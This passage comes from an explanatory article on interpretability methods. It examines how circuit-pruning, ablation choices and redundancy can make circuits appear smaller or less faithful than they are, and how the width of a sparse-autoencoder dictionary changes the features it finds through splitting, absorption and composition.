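Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, ran a similar check on a vision transformer that classifies photographs. Masks trained to make the network label pictures of one class as another, unrelated class reached 92.9% accuracy on new images. When Zhang assigned the labels at random, so that there was no rule to learn, accuracy stayed near chance at 52.5%. Pruning apparently can't produce any behavior at will, but it can connect information the network already has to an answer it would not otherwise give.

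Drori also compared the same nodes before and after pruning. In a punctuation circuit, one node distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. In a pronoun circuit, an attention head attended equally to every token and still moved the right information, because the only channels left in the circuit responded to names. In the full model, the same head attended strongly to the name, a step that someone who read only the circuit would miss.

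A third task used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. In every prompt that Drori used for pruning, the two names had different genders, so the wrong rule of picking the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name gives the same answers. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Drori tested those 77 circuits on prompts whose two names had the same gender. Many gave the right pronoun almost no probability, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

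The data are partly responsible, since more varied prompts would have exposed the wrong rule. The full model may also partly use that rule. It does better when the genders differ (89%) than when they match (81%), as it would if it relied partly on each rule. Some of the failed circuits could then be real parts of the model that a researcher would be wrong to treat as the whole. Drori's own conclusion covers only the pruning algorithm, not whether training models with sparse weights is a good idea.

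### How ablation and normalisation shrink a circuit

Layer normalisation is part of the explanation. Before each layer reads the residual stream, a transformer divides the stream's numbers by their overall size. Ablation usually reduces that size, so normalisation scales up whatever remains.

Suppose a model's components together add 6 in the direction of the right answer, and everything else in the stream adds 8 at right angles to it. The stream's length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so after normalisation the answer signal is 0.6. If pruning cuts the answer signal to 2 and the rest to 1.5, the length falls to 2.5 and the normalised signal rises to 0.8. The circuit looks more confident than the full model, although it has only a third of the original answer signal. Dividing the circuit's signal by the original length of 10 would give 0.2.

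Drori ran the full model first and reused its normalisation values in the pruned model. This made the circuits much larger at the same loss. They handled same-gender prompts better in a wide sparse model but worse in a narrower one. Freezing the normalisation therefore removes one way for a circuit to be unfaithful, but does not guarantee that it is faithful.

Pruned models are often badly calibrated, so Gao and colleagues also fit a scale and a shift to the final outputs before they measure the loss. They write that it is unclear whether this rescaling is principled in general. Like normalisation, it can turn a weak signal in the right direction into a strong one.

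The value that replaces a deleted activation matters too. Drori usually got smaller circuits with zeros than with averages, and so used zeros. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. A researcher who replied to the post had generally got smaller circuits with averages, so there seems to be no simple rule. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces each component with whichever constant gives the lowest loss, and this produces smaller circuits than earlier methods. The circuits could be smaller because the method does less accidental damage or because the constants themselves help with the task, and we can't tell which from size alone.

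Averages also depend on which prompts they are taken over. On name completion, an average over the task's own prompts still carries the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. With zeros, the circuit also has to supply that information. The LessWrong post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* concludes that the choice of ablation determines the task the circuit has to perform. Gao and colleagues take their averages from the general training data, which mostly avoids the problem. They also prefer averages to patching between paired prompts, because patching misses anything that both prompts share. In their set-or-string task, each pair uses the same variable name, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

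The effects of deleted components can also cancel out. If one component adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so the circuit looks complete without them. But deleting only one shifts the score by 5, so both matter to the model. Another reply to Drori's post suggests that tiny circuits can produce almost any result this way, because a search through a large network can pick groups of important components to delete whose effects cancel as needed to produce that result.

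Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because unnatural activations should hurt a circuit far more often than they help. This is plausible for an ablation chosen at random, but a pruning algorithm keeps the ablations that help. If it finds enough of them, it can produce a nonsense circuit like Drori's.

### Three copies of one mechanism

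Redundancy is another reason a model may not depend on its smallest sufficient circuit. Suppose a model gives the right answer when a score exceeds 1, and three identical copies of a mechanism each add 2 to the score. One copy is the smallest sufficient circuit, since it gives a score of 2 by itself. But removing that copy from the intact model only lowers the score from 6 to 4, so the model still gives the right answer.

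A necessity test would catch this. It would not catch a slightly different case, in which the score must exceed 3:

| | Score must exceed 1 | Score must exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient circuit | 1 copy, score 2 | 2 copies, score 4 |
| Intact model without that circuit | score 4, still right | score 2, wrong |
| Identical copies left out | 2 | 1 |

With the higher threshold, the two-copy circuit is both sufficient and necessary, but it leaves out a copy that does exactly the same work as the two it includes.

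Which copies end up in the circuit is also arbitrary. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, saw this when they compared dense and sparse models trained to write steps of simple logical proofs. The top ten attention heads in the two models' circuits overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random.

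Real models contain this kind of redundancy. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built the circuit for name completion in GPT-2 Small by hand. Three "name mover" heads near its end attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When the researchers removed all three at once, the margin in favour of the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, had caused this redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites theoretical work in which gradient descent alone can produce it.

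Unlike the three copies, most backup heads do little of the copying until the name movers are gone. A circuit that leaves out the backup heads could therefore be a fair account of an ordinary run. But it would badly mislead someone who wanted to remove the behaviour by deleting the circuit, because the backup heads would then do more of the copying.

Wang and colleagues wanted their explanation to cover the backups as well, so they proposed a test of completeness. Let *F* be the average margin in favour of the right name. For every subset *K* of the circuit *C*, removing *K* from the circuit should have nearly the same result as removing it from the full model *M*:

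$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0$$

In the example with a threshold of 1, let *K* be the single copy in the circuit. Without *K*, the circuit scores 0 and the model scores 4, so the circuit is incomplete. Removing one copy also shows that the two-copy circuit is incomplete, because the circuit drops to 2 and fails while the model drops to 4 and succeeds.

The name-completion circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin and looked complete when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. They then searched, adding one head at a time, for the subsets whose removal made the circuit and the full model differ most. The difference reached 3.09, compared with the full model's margin of 3.56. These subsets mixed heads of several types, and the researchers could not interpret most of them. Nobody can check every subset, because a circuit of 26 heads has 67 million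 of them.

Redundancy appears even in weight-sparse models. In Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting model, attention layers 2 and 3 both write to the channel that records how deeply a list is nested, and one head in layer 3 is essentially a second copy of the circuit in layer 2. To simplify the description, the researchers removed layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's. To check that layer 3 added almost nothing new, they replaced its signal with a multiple of layer 2's, which raised the loss by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the signal. This simplification seems a sensible way to explain the algorithm, and the researchers disclose it, but the resulting seven-node diagram omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that the model uses.

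### Tests that look beyond the circuit

Necessity tests are now fairly common. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) requires a circuit to reproduce the model's behaviour and the behaviour to collapse when the circuit is removed. It starts from the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which its model completes with "eat". In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95, with a median size of 12. The paper calls its necessity test "completeness", but it is weaker than Wang and colleagues' test because the two-copy circuit would pass it.

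A collapse also doesn't show that the circuit is specific to the task, because removing parts that every task depends on would cause one too. Sheng and Fu controlled for this with related tasks. They found parts that appeared in the circuits for two-step proofs but not in those for the corresponding single steps. Removing these parts from a sparse model reduced its accuracy on the two-step proofs but had little effect on the single steps.

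Drori also tested necessity by finding the 20 or so nodes whose removal did the most damage to the full model and counting how many were in each circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. Drori was reluctant to conclude much from this, because many of the missing nodes were active on almost every input and may only have kept the network's activations in their normal range.

Removal alone can miss redundant components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) breaks circuits down into logic gates. Two heads form an OR gate if either is enough to produce the right answer, as in the toy network where ACDC found only one of the two inputs. Removing one head doesn't change the answer, but restoring either one in a corrupted run corrects it. Two heads form an AND gate if both are necessary, so removing either one makes the answer wrong and restoring only one doesn't correct it. The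 paper combines removal with restoration to find both kinds of gate, as well as heads whose effects add up. The researcher still has to measure the score as well as the answer. With three copies and a threshold of 3, removing one copy leaves the answer right and restoring one leaves it wrong, so neither test would detect any single copy from the answer alone.

Other researchers focus on what happens outside the circuit. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study from the company Goodfire, split each weight matrix of a small language model into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. For each token, a second network gives every subcomponent *c* an importance *g*<sub>c</sub> between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask *m*<sub>c</sub> and compares the outputs:

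$$m_c \in [g_c, 1], \qquad D_{KL}(\text{original output}\,\|\,\text{masked output}) \approx 0 \ \text{ for every allowed } m$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 must stay, but those with importance 0 can be kept, removed or partly removed in any combination, and the output should hardly change. Since no one can try every combination, training uses some random masks and some adversarial ones, which are optimized by gradient ascent to damage the output as much as possible.

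This test deals with cancellation, because an adversary can remove one half of a cancelling pair and keep the other. It would also reject Drori's nonsense circuit, because the adversary can choose to remove nothing, and the intact model doesn't do the nonsense task. The test is less effective against redundancy. If the circuit holds one of three copies and the score only has to exceed 1, the adversary can move the score anywhere between 2 and 6 without changing the answer. The test detects the missing copies only if it measures the score itself.

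The Goodfire model has 67 million weights, and its decomposition has 9,972 subcomponents in regular use, of which 205 matter for an average token. How well the explanation holds up depends on how hard the adversary tries:

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Deleting all the weight matrices gives a divergence of about 67, so the explanation has clearly failed by 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack. According to one reply to Drori's post, an unrestricted adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The Goodfire test therefore makes the adversary use the same choices across a whole batch of text. Researchers still have to judge how strong the adversary should be, and they could make an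 explanation look better or worse by changing the adversary's strength.

### Comparing circuit sizes between models

A search that can shrink a circuit can also create a difference in size between two models. Zhang compared a vision transformer with copies that had 70% or 90% of their weights pruned after training. The pruned copies' circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the original's, but the copies had fewer weights everywhere, so this doesn't by itself show that their circuits were simpler. Their circuits included slightly more of the network's nodes, 15.6–15.9% compared with 15.0% for the original.

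Zhang tried to make the comparison fair. The masks had to match each model's decisions, so a circuit gained nothing from correcting the model's mistakes. Normalisation could not scale activations up more than it would in the full model. Zhang then trimmed the circuits until they all had the same chance-corrected agreement with their models.

These choices affected the result. On a sample of 20 classes, the circuits of one 90%-pruned copy were 0.29 percentage points larger than the original's with the limit on normalisation and 2.32 points smaller without it, although neither difference was statistically clear. The order of the training images also mattered. That copy's circuits were 1.46 points larger than the original's with shuffled images, and 6.1 points larger when Zhang showed the algorithm all the images of the target class first.

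A modest difference in circuit size, measured with one search procedure, is therefore poor evidence that one model is simpler than another. The 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues found is far larger than any of these effects, so they don't overturn it. Gao's models also learned under the sparsity constraint from the start, whereas Zhang removed weights from a network that had already learned without it.

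A circuit can be a good guide to what the model depends on even when its exact size and membership are uncertain. When Zhang pruned the network without retraining, restoring the missing weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number of weights from elsewhere undid at most 42%. But across two runs of the search with the same image order, only 65% of the nodes that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in both.

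### How many parts a faithful explanation may need

Some researchers doubt that a faithful explanation has to be small. Training rewards a network for accurate predictions, not for using few components, and perhaps every attention head in GPT-2 Small contributes a little to each output. If so, failing to find a small circuit may be the correct result, and any small circuit that a search does find may leave out much of the computation.

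The main counterargument comes from superposition. The known ways of fitting more computations into a layer than it has neurons work only if few of those computations are active on any one input. But "few" is relative, and a computation that used 1% of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 MLP neurons would be sparse by this standard and still involve about 370 of them.

Stricter tests seem to require larger explanations. Drori's circuit for the pronoun task went from about 10 nodes when removed nodes were replaced with zeros to an expected 100 or so when they were replaced with averages. Bushnaq and colleagues needed 205 subcomponents per token for a model with only four layers, and even those were not quite enough. Keeping only the subcomponents with some importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Gao and colleagues expect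 circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and say that some of that behaviour may have no simple description.

Bushnaq and colleagues still prefer the explanation with fewer parts when two explanations capture the model equally well and their parts are about equally complex. Drori's 10-node and 100-node circuits don't meet that condition. They reach a similar loss under different ablations, and nobody has shown that the smaller one captures as much of what the model does.

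## What changes when a feature dictionary gets wider

The parts of an explanation have to be defined before they can be counted. In most circuits, the parts are attention heads, MLP blocks or neurons, which are defined by the network's design. An SAE learns its parts from data, and the researcher decides in advance how many it can learn. This number, the dictionary width, affects what the latents stand for as well as how many there are.

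### Four changes to the latents

Sometimes a broad latent splits into several specific ones. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, it became three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

A wider dictionary can also contain a latent for something that had none before, such as a particular chemical element. In composition, two latents merge into a compound, so that "blue" and "square" become "blue square". In absorption, a general latent remains but stops activating on some cases because a more specific latent now covers them. For example, a latent for female words might stop activating on "Lily" once "Lily" has its own latent.

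Only the new latent adds information that the narrower dictionary lacked. The other three mostly describe the same information in different units, and absorption also makes the general latent's label wrong.

### Rare concepts need wide dictionaries

The best evidence on new latents comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). Researchers at Anthropic trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. To look for a concept, they gave the model a phrase that named it and took the five latents with the highest activations on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

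Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The team then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (elements, cities, animals and foods) and found that a concept has an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency is slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

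A latent counts as live if it activates at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary were dead, compared with 65% in the largest, which had only about 12 million live ones. The budget an SAE uses can therefore be much smaller than its nominal width.

The frequencies are approximate because the team counted words, and a search for "lead" also finds uses unrelated to the metal. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled the model's training text, so the rule may reflect what the SAEs saw often rather than what the model learned well.

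A model can have a concept that has no latent in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Several broader latents can together identify a concept. They suggest that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City.

New latents and splitting both occurred in the same set of dictionaries. A group of earthquake latents appeared in the dictionaries with 4 million and 34 million latents but had no counterpart in the one with 1 million. "San Francisco" had one latent in the smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest.

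### Why a sparsity penalty rewards compounds

Leask and colleagues explain composition with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, and every input is one of the nine coloured shapes. An SAE could have one latent for each colour and one for each shape, or one for each combination.

| | Separate latents | Compound latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents needed | 6 | 9 |
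| Active on each input | 2 | 1 |
| Penalty of λ per active latent | 2λ | λ |
| Penalty of λ times total activation | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the penalty, which is lower for the compounds. The last row assumes that each colour and shape is a direction of length 1 and that these directions are at right angles. "Blue" plus "square" then has length √2, so a single "blue square" latent needs an activation of about 1.41, while separate "blue" and "square" latents need 1 each, for a total of 2.

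Six latents are too few to give each of nine combinations its own latent, and the gap grows quickly. Three properties with ten possible values each need 30 latents to represent every value separately, or 1,000 to represent every combination. A researcher who widens the dictionary to find more features may therefore get combinations of features that the narrower dictionary already had. In the nine-latent dictionary, no latent represents "blue" alone, although the network represents blue separately.

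### How a general latent develops gaps

The same arithmetic produces absorption when one feature never occurs without another. For example, the feature "starts with S" is present whenever the word "short" appears, so the SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaving the "starts with S" latent off.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this in an SAE with about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One latent looked like a good detector of words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. The researchers had used a probe to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent was only about a fifth as well aligned with this direction as the main S latent, but it activated about five times as strongly,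 so it supplied a similar amount of the S signal.

Ablating the "short" latent hurt the model's spelling of that word far more than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the S direction from the "short" latent, ablating it had no significant effect. The general S information had moved into the latent for "short", and the model was using it there.

The effect also appeared in an SAE with four latents trained on artificial data made from four features. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the general latent did not activate if the specific feature was present, and the specific latent pointed along the sum of both features' directions. Absorption can therefore occur without spare latents. Extra width probably makes it more common by adding specific latents that can take over cases from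 general ones.

To measure absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens whose first letter the probe classified correctly but which activated none of the latents for that letter. They counted a token as absorbed if a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, accounted for most of the effect on the model's first-letter prediction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly. It was higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher when fewer latents were active. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 0.35.

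The true rates are probably higher, because the measure misses cases in which the general latent is only weakly active or several latents carry the letter information together. The measure also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token.

Ordinary splitting is less of a problem than absorption. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L", and anyone who looks can find both. Absorption is harder to notice because researchers usually label a latent from the examples that activate it most, and those examples all fit the label.

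### How much of a wider dictionary is new

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with the same sparsity penalty, to see what each doubling in width added. The error is the average squared difference between the network's activations and the SAE's version of them. The last column shows how well the model performs when it runs on the SAE's version, on a scale where mean-ablating the layer counts as 0%.

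| Dictionary width | Active count | Error | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 93.7% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 94.9% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 95.8% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 96.3% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 97.0% |

Some of the early improvement comes from more latents being active. From 6,144 latents onwards, the active count barely changes but the error still falls from 1.63 to 1.14, so width helps by itself, though each doubling helps less than the one before.

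A lower error could come from new information or from a finer description of old information. To separate the two, Leask and colleagues invented SAE stitching, which copies latents from one SAE into another. If *L*<sub>0</sub> is the set of latents kept from the narrow SAE and *L*<sub>1</sub> the set taken from the wide one, the stitched reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in L_0} f_{0,i}(x)\,w_{0,i} + \sum_{j \in L_1} f_{1,j}(x)\,w_{1,j}$$

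Here *f* is a latent's activation, *w* is its direction, and *b* is the average of the two SAEs' constant terms, weighted by the number of latents from each. The error should fall if a copied latent carries information that the narrow SAE lacks, and rise if it duplicates information already there, because the stitched SAE then includes that information twice.

Nobody can test every combination of latents, so the researchers sort them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. They call a latent in the wide SAE novel if

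$$\max_j \cos(w_{1,i},\, w_{0,j}) < 0.7$$

This means that no latent in the narrow SAE points in nearly the same direction. They call the rest reconstruction latents.

Of the 1,536 latents in the wide SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the narrow SAE. One of those 657 responds to "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the narrow SAE, with a similarity of only 0.35, responds to words like "suggest" and "note". On text where the "make sure" latent is active, the narrow SAE's error rises by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the wide SAE.

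A threshold of 0.7 is a rough guide. Bussmann and Leask call it somewhat arbitrary in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier report on the same experiments. When they added latents one at a time to the narrow SAE, 628 of the 657 novel latents reduced the error, but so did 281 of the 879 reconstruction latents. Almost all the latents the threshold selects therefore help, but it misses nearly a third of the latents that do. Random differences between training runs explain little of the result, since 94% of latents had a close match when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width.

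Adding all 657 novel latents cut the narrow SAE's error by almost 10%, about half of the gap between the two dictionaries. The comparison slightly favors the stitched SAE because any SAE can reduce its error by using more latents per token, and Bussmann and Leask's stitched SAE averaged 53.1 active latents, compared with 39.5 in the ordinary 1,536-latent dictionary.

The researchers then replaced latents in the narrow SAE with the matching reconstruction latents from the wide one. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, as expected if the wide dictionary expresses the same information with fewer latents at a time. Some wide latents closely matched several narrow ones, which composition can explain but splitting can't.

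### Taking compound latents apart

If a latent is a compound, we should be able to break it down. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents instead of on a network's activations. They trained it to rewrite each latent's direction in the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents as a sum of about four entries from a new dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents".

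The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As a check, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

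The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from an ordinary SAE of similar width, then retraining the encoder, made the fit only slightly worse. The "Einstein" latent in the wide dictionary is therefore approximately a sum of latents from a narrow one.

Leask and colleagues use these results to argue against the idea that an SAE can find canonical units, a list of features that is unique, complete and atomic. Stitching shows that the narrower dictionaries in each comparison lack information that a wider one has, so a researcher can't treat their latents as a complete list. It does not show whether any wider dictionary would be complete.

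Meta-SAEs test whether latents are atomic, and they show that many latents in a wide dictionary share parts that people can recognise. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The other 45% could be further parts that 2,304 meta-latents were too few to capture, or something specific to a concept, such as Einstein, that no combination of general concepts supplies. The meta-latents may not be atomic either, since a meta-SAE has its own width and its own limit on active entries. And even if a direction can be written as a sum of parts, the network may not compute it by adding them.

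The evidence also comes from only two language models. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers compared just two widths and had to lower the similarity threshold to 0.4.

### A theory of when features split

*A is for Absorption* proves that absorption lowers the training loss in one simple case. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a more general condition that any optimal dictionary must meet, whatever data it describes. Dorrell derives it by asking which sets of latents no small adjustment can improve.

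Let *z*<sup>[*i*]</sup> be the list of latent values on input *i*. Subtract each latent's average, giving *z̄*<sup>[*i*]</sup>, and rescale so that each latent's lowest value is −1. For every latent *d*, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

$$-\cos(\theta_d) \in \text{Convex hull}\left\{\frac{\bar{z}^{[i]}}{|\min_j \bar{z}^{[j]}|} \;:\; z_d^{[i]} = 0\right\}$$

The left side lists the cosine similarities between latent *d* and all the latents, with the signs reversed. The set on the right contains the rescaled values on every input where latent *d* is off. Its convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all these values. With two latents, the hull is the range of values that one takes while the other is off.

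Dorrell's example is a pair of latents, "dog" and "labrador". Suppose "dog" is active on 10% of inputs and "labrador" on 1%, and each has a value of 1 whenever it is active. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the rescaled value of "labrador" on those inputs is always −1. Because this range is a single point, the condition holds only if the cosine between the two latents' directions is exactly 1, which would make the directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both latents.

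Absorption fixes this by turning "dog" into "dog but not labrador", which is active on 9% of inputs. When "dog but not labrador" is off, "labrador" can be on or off, so its rescaled value ranges from −1 to 99. When "labrador" is off, the rescaled value of "dog but not labrador" ranges from −1 to about 10. Both ranges include every possible cosine, so the pair is stable. Splitting "dog" into one latent per breed works for the same reason, since no two of those latents are ever active together. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one piece is "everything else".

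A wider dictionary changes what a researcher can infer from a missing latent. If the dictionary has latents for many dog breeds but none for dogs in general, the network may have no general concept of a dog, or it may use that concept constantly. The training objective would leave out the general latent in either case.

The theory also predicts that splitting continues as width grows. If two latents are active on an input, a single latent that points straight at that input can replace them with less total activation, as "blue square" replaced "blue" and "square". With unlimited width, the process can continue until each direction that contains data points has its own latent. It stops earlier if the reconstruction error on every data point is at most λ, so the penalty helps determine how many latents are worth having. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a randomly constructed dictionary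 of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two.

Dorrell tested the condition on an existing SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. The same SAE violated it on French and German Wikipedia and computer code, which it had not seen in training. Many of these violations were hierarchies. For example, a latent for French loanwords, which is rarely active in English, was active across much of the French text, including every time a certain grammatical latent was active. Researchers could therefore use the condition to detect when a dictionary no longer suits the data.

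Meeting the condition does not prove that an SAE is optimal, and Dorrell's theory leaves out the limits that a real encoder imposes. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but they never recovered all the features or merged features in the way that theory predicts for an optimum. Real SAEs may therefore have faults from imperfect training as well as from the objective.

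The price of an active latent matters alongside width. *HiPACE* (2026) considers *k* specific features, such as kinds of fruit, that are active at the same time and share a general direction. Using one general latent for all of them saves *k* − 1 active latents but loses the details that distinguish them. If α measures the size of each detail, the general latent becomes cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

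With three features and α = 0.5, the boundary is at λ = 0.375. *HiPACE* also calls this absorption, although here the general latent takes over from the specific ones.

Some splits may reflect patterns in the data that make no difference to what the network does. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) trained SAEs to preserve GPT-2 Small's final predictions instead of one layer's activations. Among SAEs that reduced the model's performance by similar amounts, an ordinary one had about 26,000 live latents, with 69 active on average, while one trained to preserve both the predictions and the activations in later layers had 15,000, with 37 active. The second SAE's latents were also less tightly clustered, which suggests less splitting, though average similarity differed by only 0.04.

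### Training several widths at once

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to keep general latents intact as width grows. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and has to reconstruct the activations several times, using only the first few latents, then more, then all of them. The main part of its loss adds up the errors:

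$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2$$

𝓜 is the list of nested widths, and the reconstruction *x̂*<sub>1:*m*</sub> uses only the first *m* latents. For Gemma-2-2B, the widths were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

This paper's "Lily" example shows why nesting helps. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smaller nested dictionaries may have no "Lily" latent, so if the general latent did not fire on "Lily", those dictionaries would reconstruct the word badly and the loss would rise. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a female-names latent without these gaps and had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

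For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers compared it with an ordinary SAE of the same width, with both limited to an average of 40 active latents.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The small loss in reconstruction is expected, because "Lily" now uses two active latents where one would do. Training also took about 50% longer. As the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse.

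When Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on their widest dictionaries, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the ordinary latents' directions and 42% in the Matryoshka latents' directions. This suggests that the Matryoshka dictionary has fewer compound latents, but 42% is still a lot for a dictionary designed to discourage them. Either many compounds remain or latents can share directions for other reasons, so the 55% that Leask and colleagues found for GPT-2 is hard to interpret without a baseline.

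Matryoshka SAEs don't remove the choice of budget, because someone still has to choose the nested widths. With three levels instead of five, absorption got worse but the model's performance was better preserved. With ten levels, absorption improved slightly, but performance fell and the latents became harder to interpret. On models trained to play board games, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

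### One audit at three widths

Suppose an auditor has three dictionaries like Anthropic's and wants to know whether a model represents invoice fraud, a concept that comes up about once in 2.5 million tokens. By the frequency rule, the smallest dictionary probably has no latent for it, and the middle one has a slightly better than even chance of having one. The largest has 12 million live latents, so the concept could easily be split across several of them, as "San Francisco" was.

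| Dictionary width | What the auditor finds | What the report might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | No latent | The model does not represent invoice fraud |
| 4 million | One latent | The model has a single representation of invoice fraud |
| 34 million | Twelve latents, for altered dates, invented suppliers and so on | The model treats each kind of fraud separately |

The model is the same in all three cases. The first conclusion would be wrong if the model represented invoice fraud through its broader concepts of invoices and deception. An auditor who believed the second conclusion might expect to remove the concept by switching off one latent, but doing so in the largest dictionary would leave eleven others. If the largest dictionary also had a general fraud latent that failed to activate on some kinds of fraud, a monitor that relied on it could miss every altered date.

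The auditor can catch some of these errors with labelled examples of fraud. Training a probe on them can show whether the activations contain the information, and testing each latent on them shows which cases it misses. Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE they tested for Gemma-2-2B detected first letters as well as a probe did. The auditor may also need to group related latents. Bussmann and Leask report that a weekday latent in the 768-latent GPT-2 dictionary lies close to the average of the separate Monday-to-Sunday latents in the 49,152-latent one, so averaging the twelve fraud latents might recover a general fraud direction.

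Leask and colleagues used the single best latent from each GPT-2 dictionary to classify text in eight datasets. Accuracy did not rise steadily with width, and the pattern varied by dataset, so we can't assume the widest dictionary is best.

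## Whether wider dictionaries approach one fixed list of features

Researchers disagree about whether a wider dictionary would settle the matter for an auditor who gets three different answers from three dictionaries.

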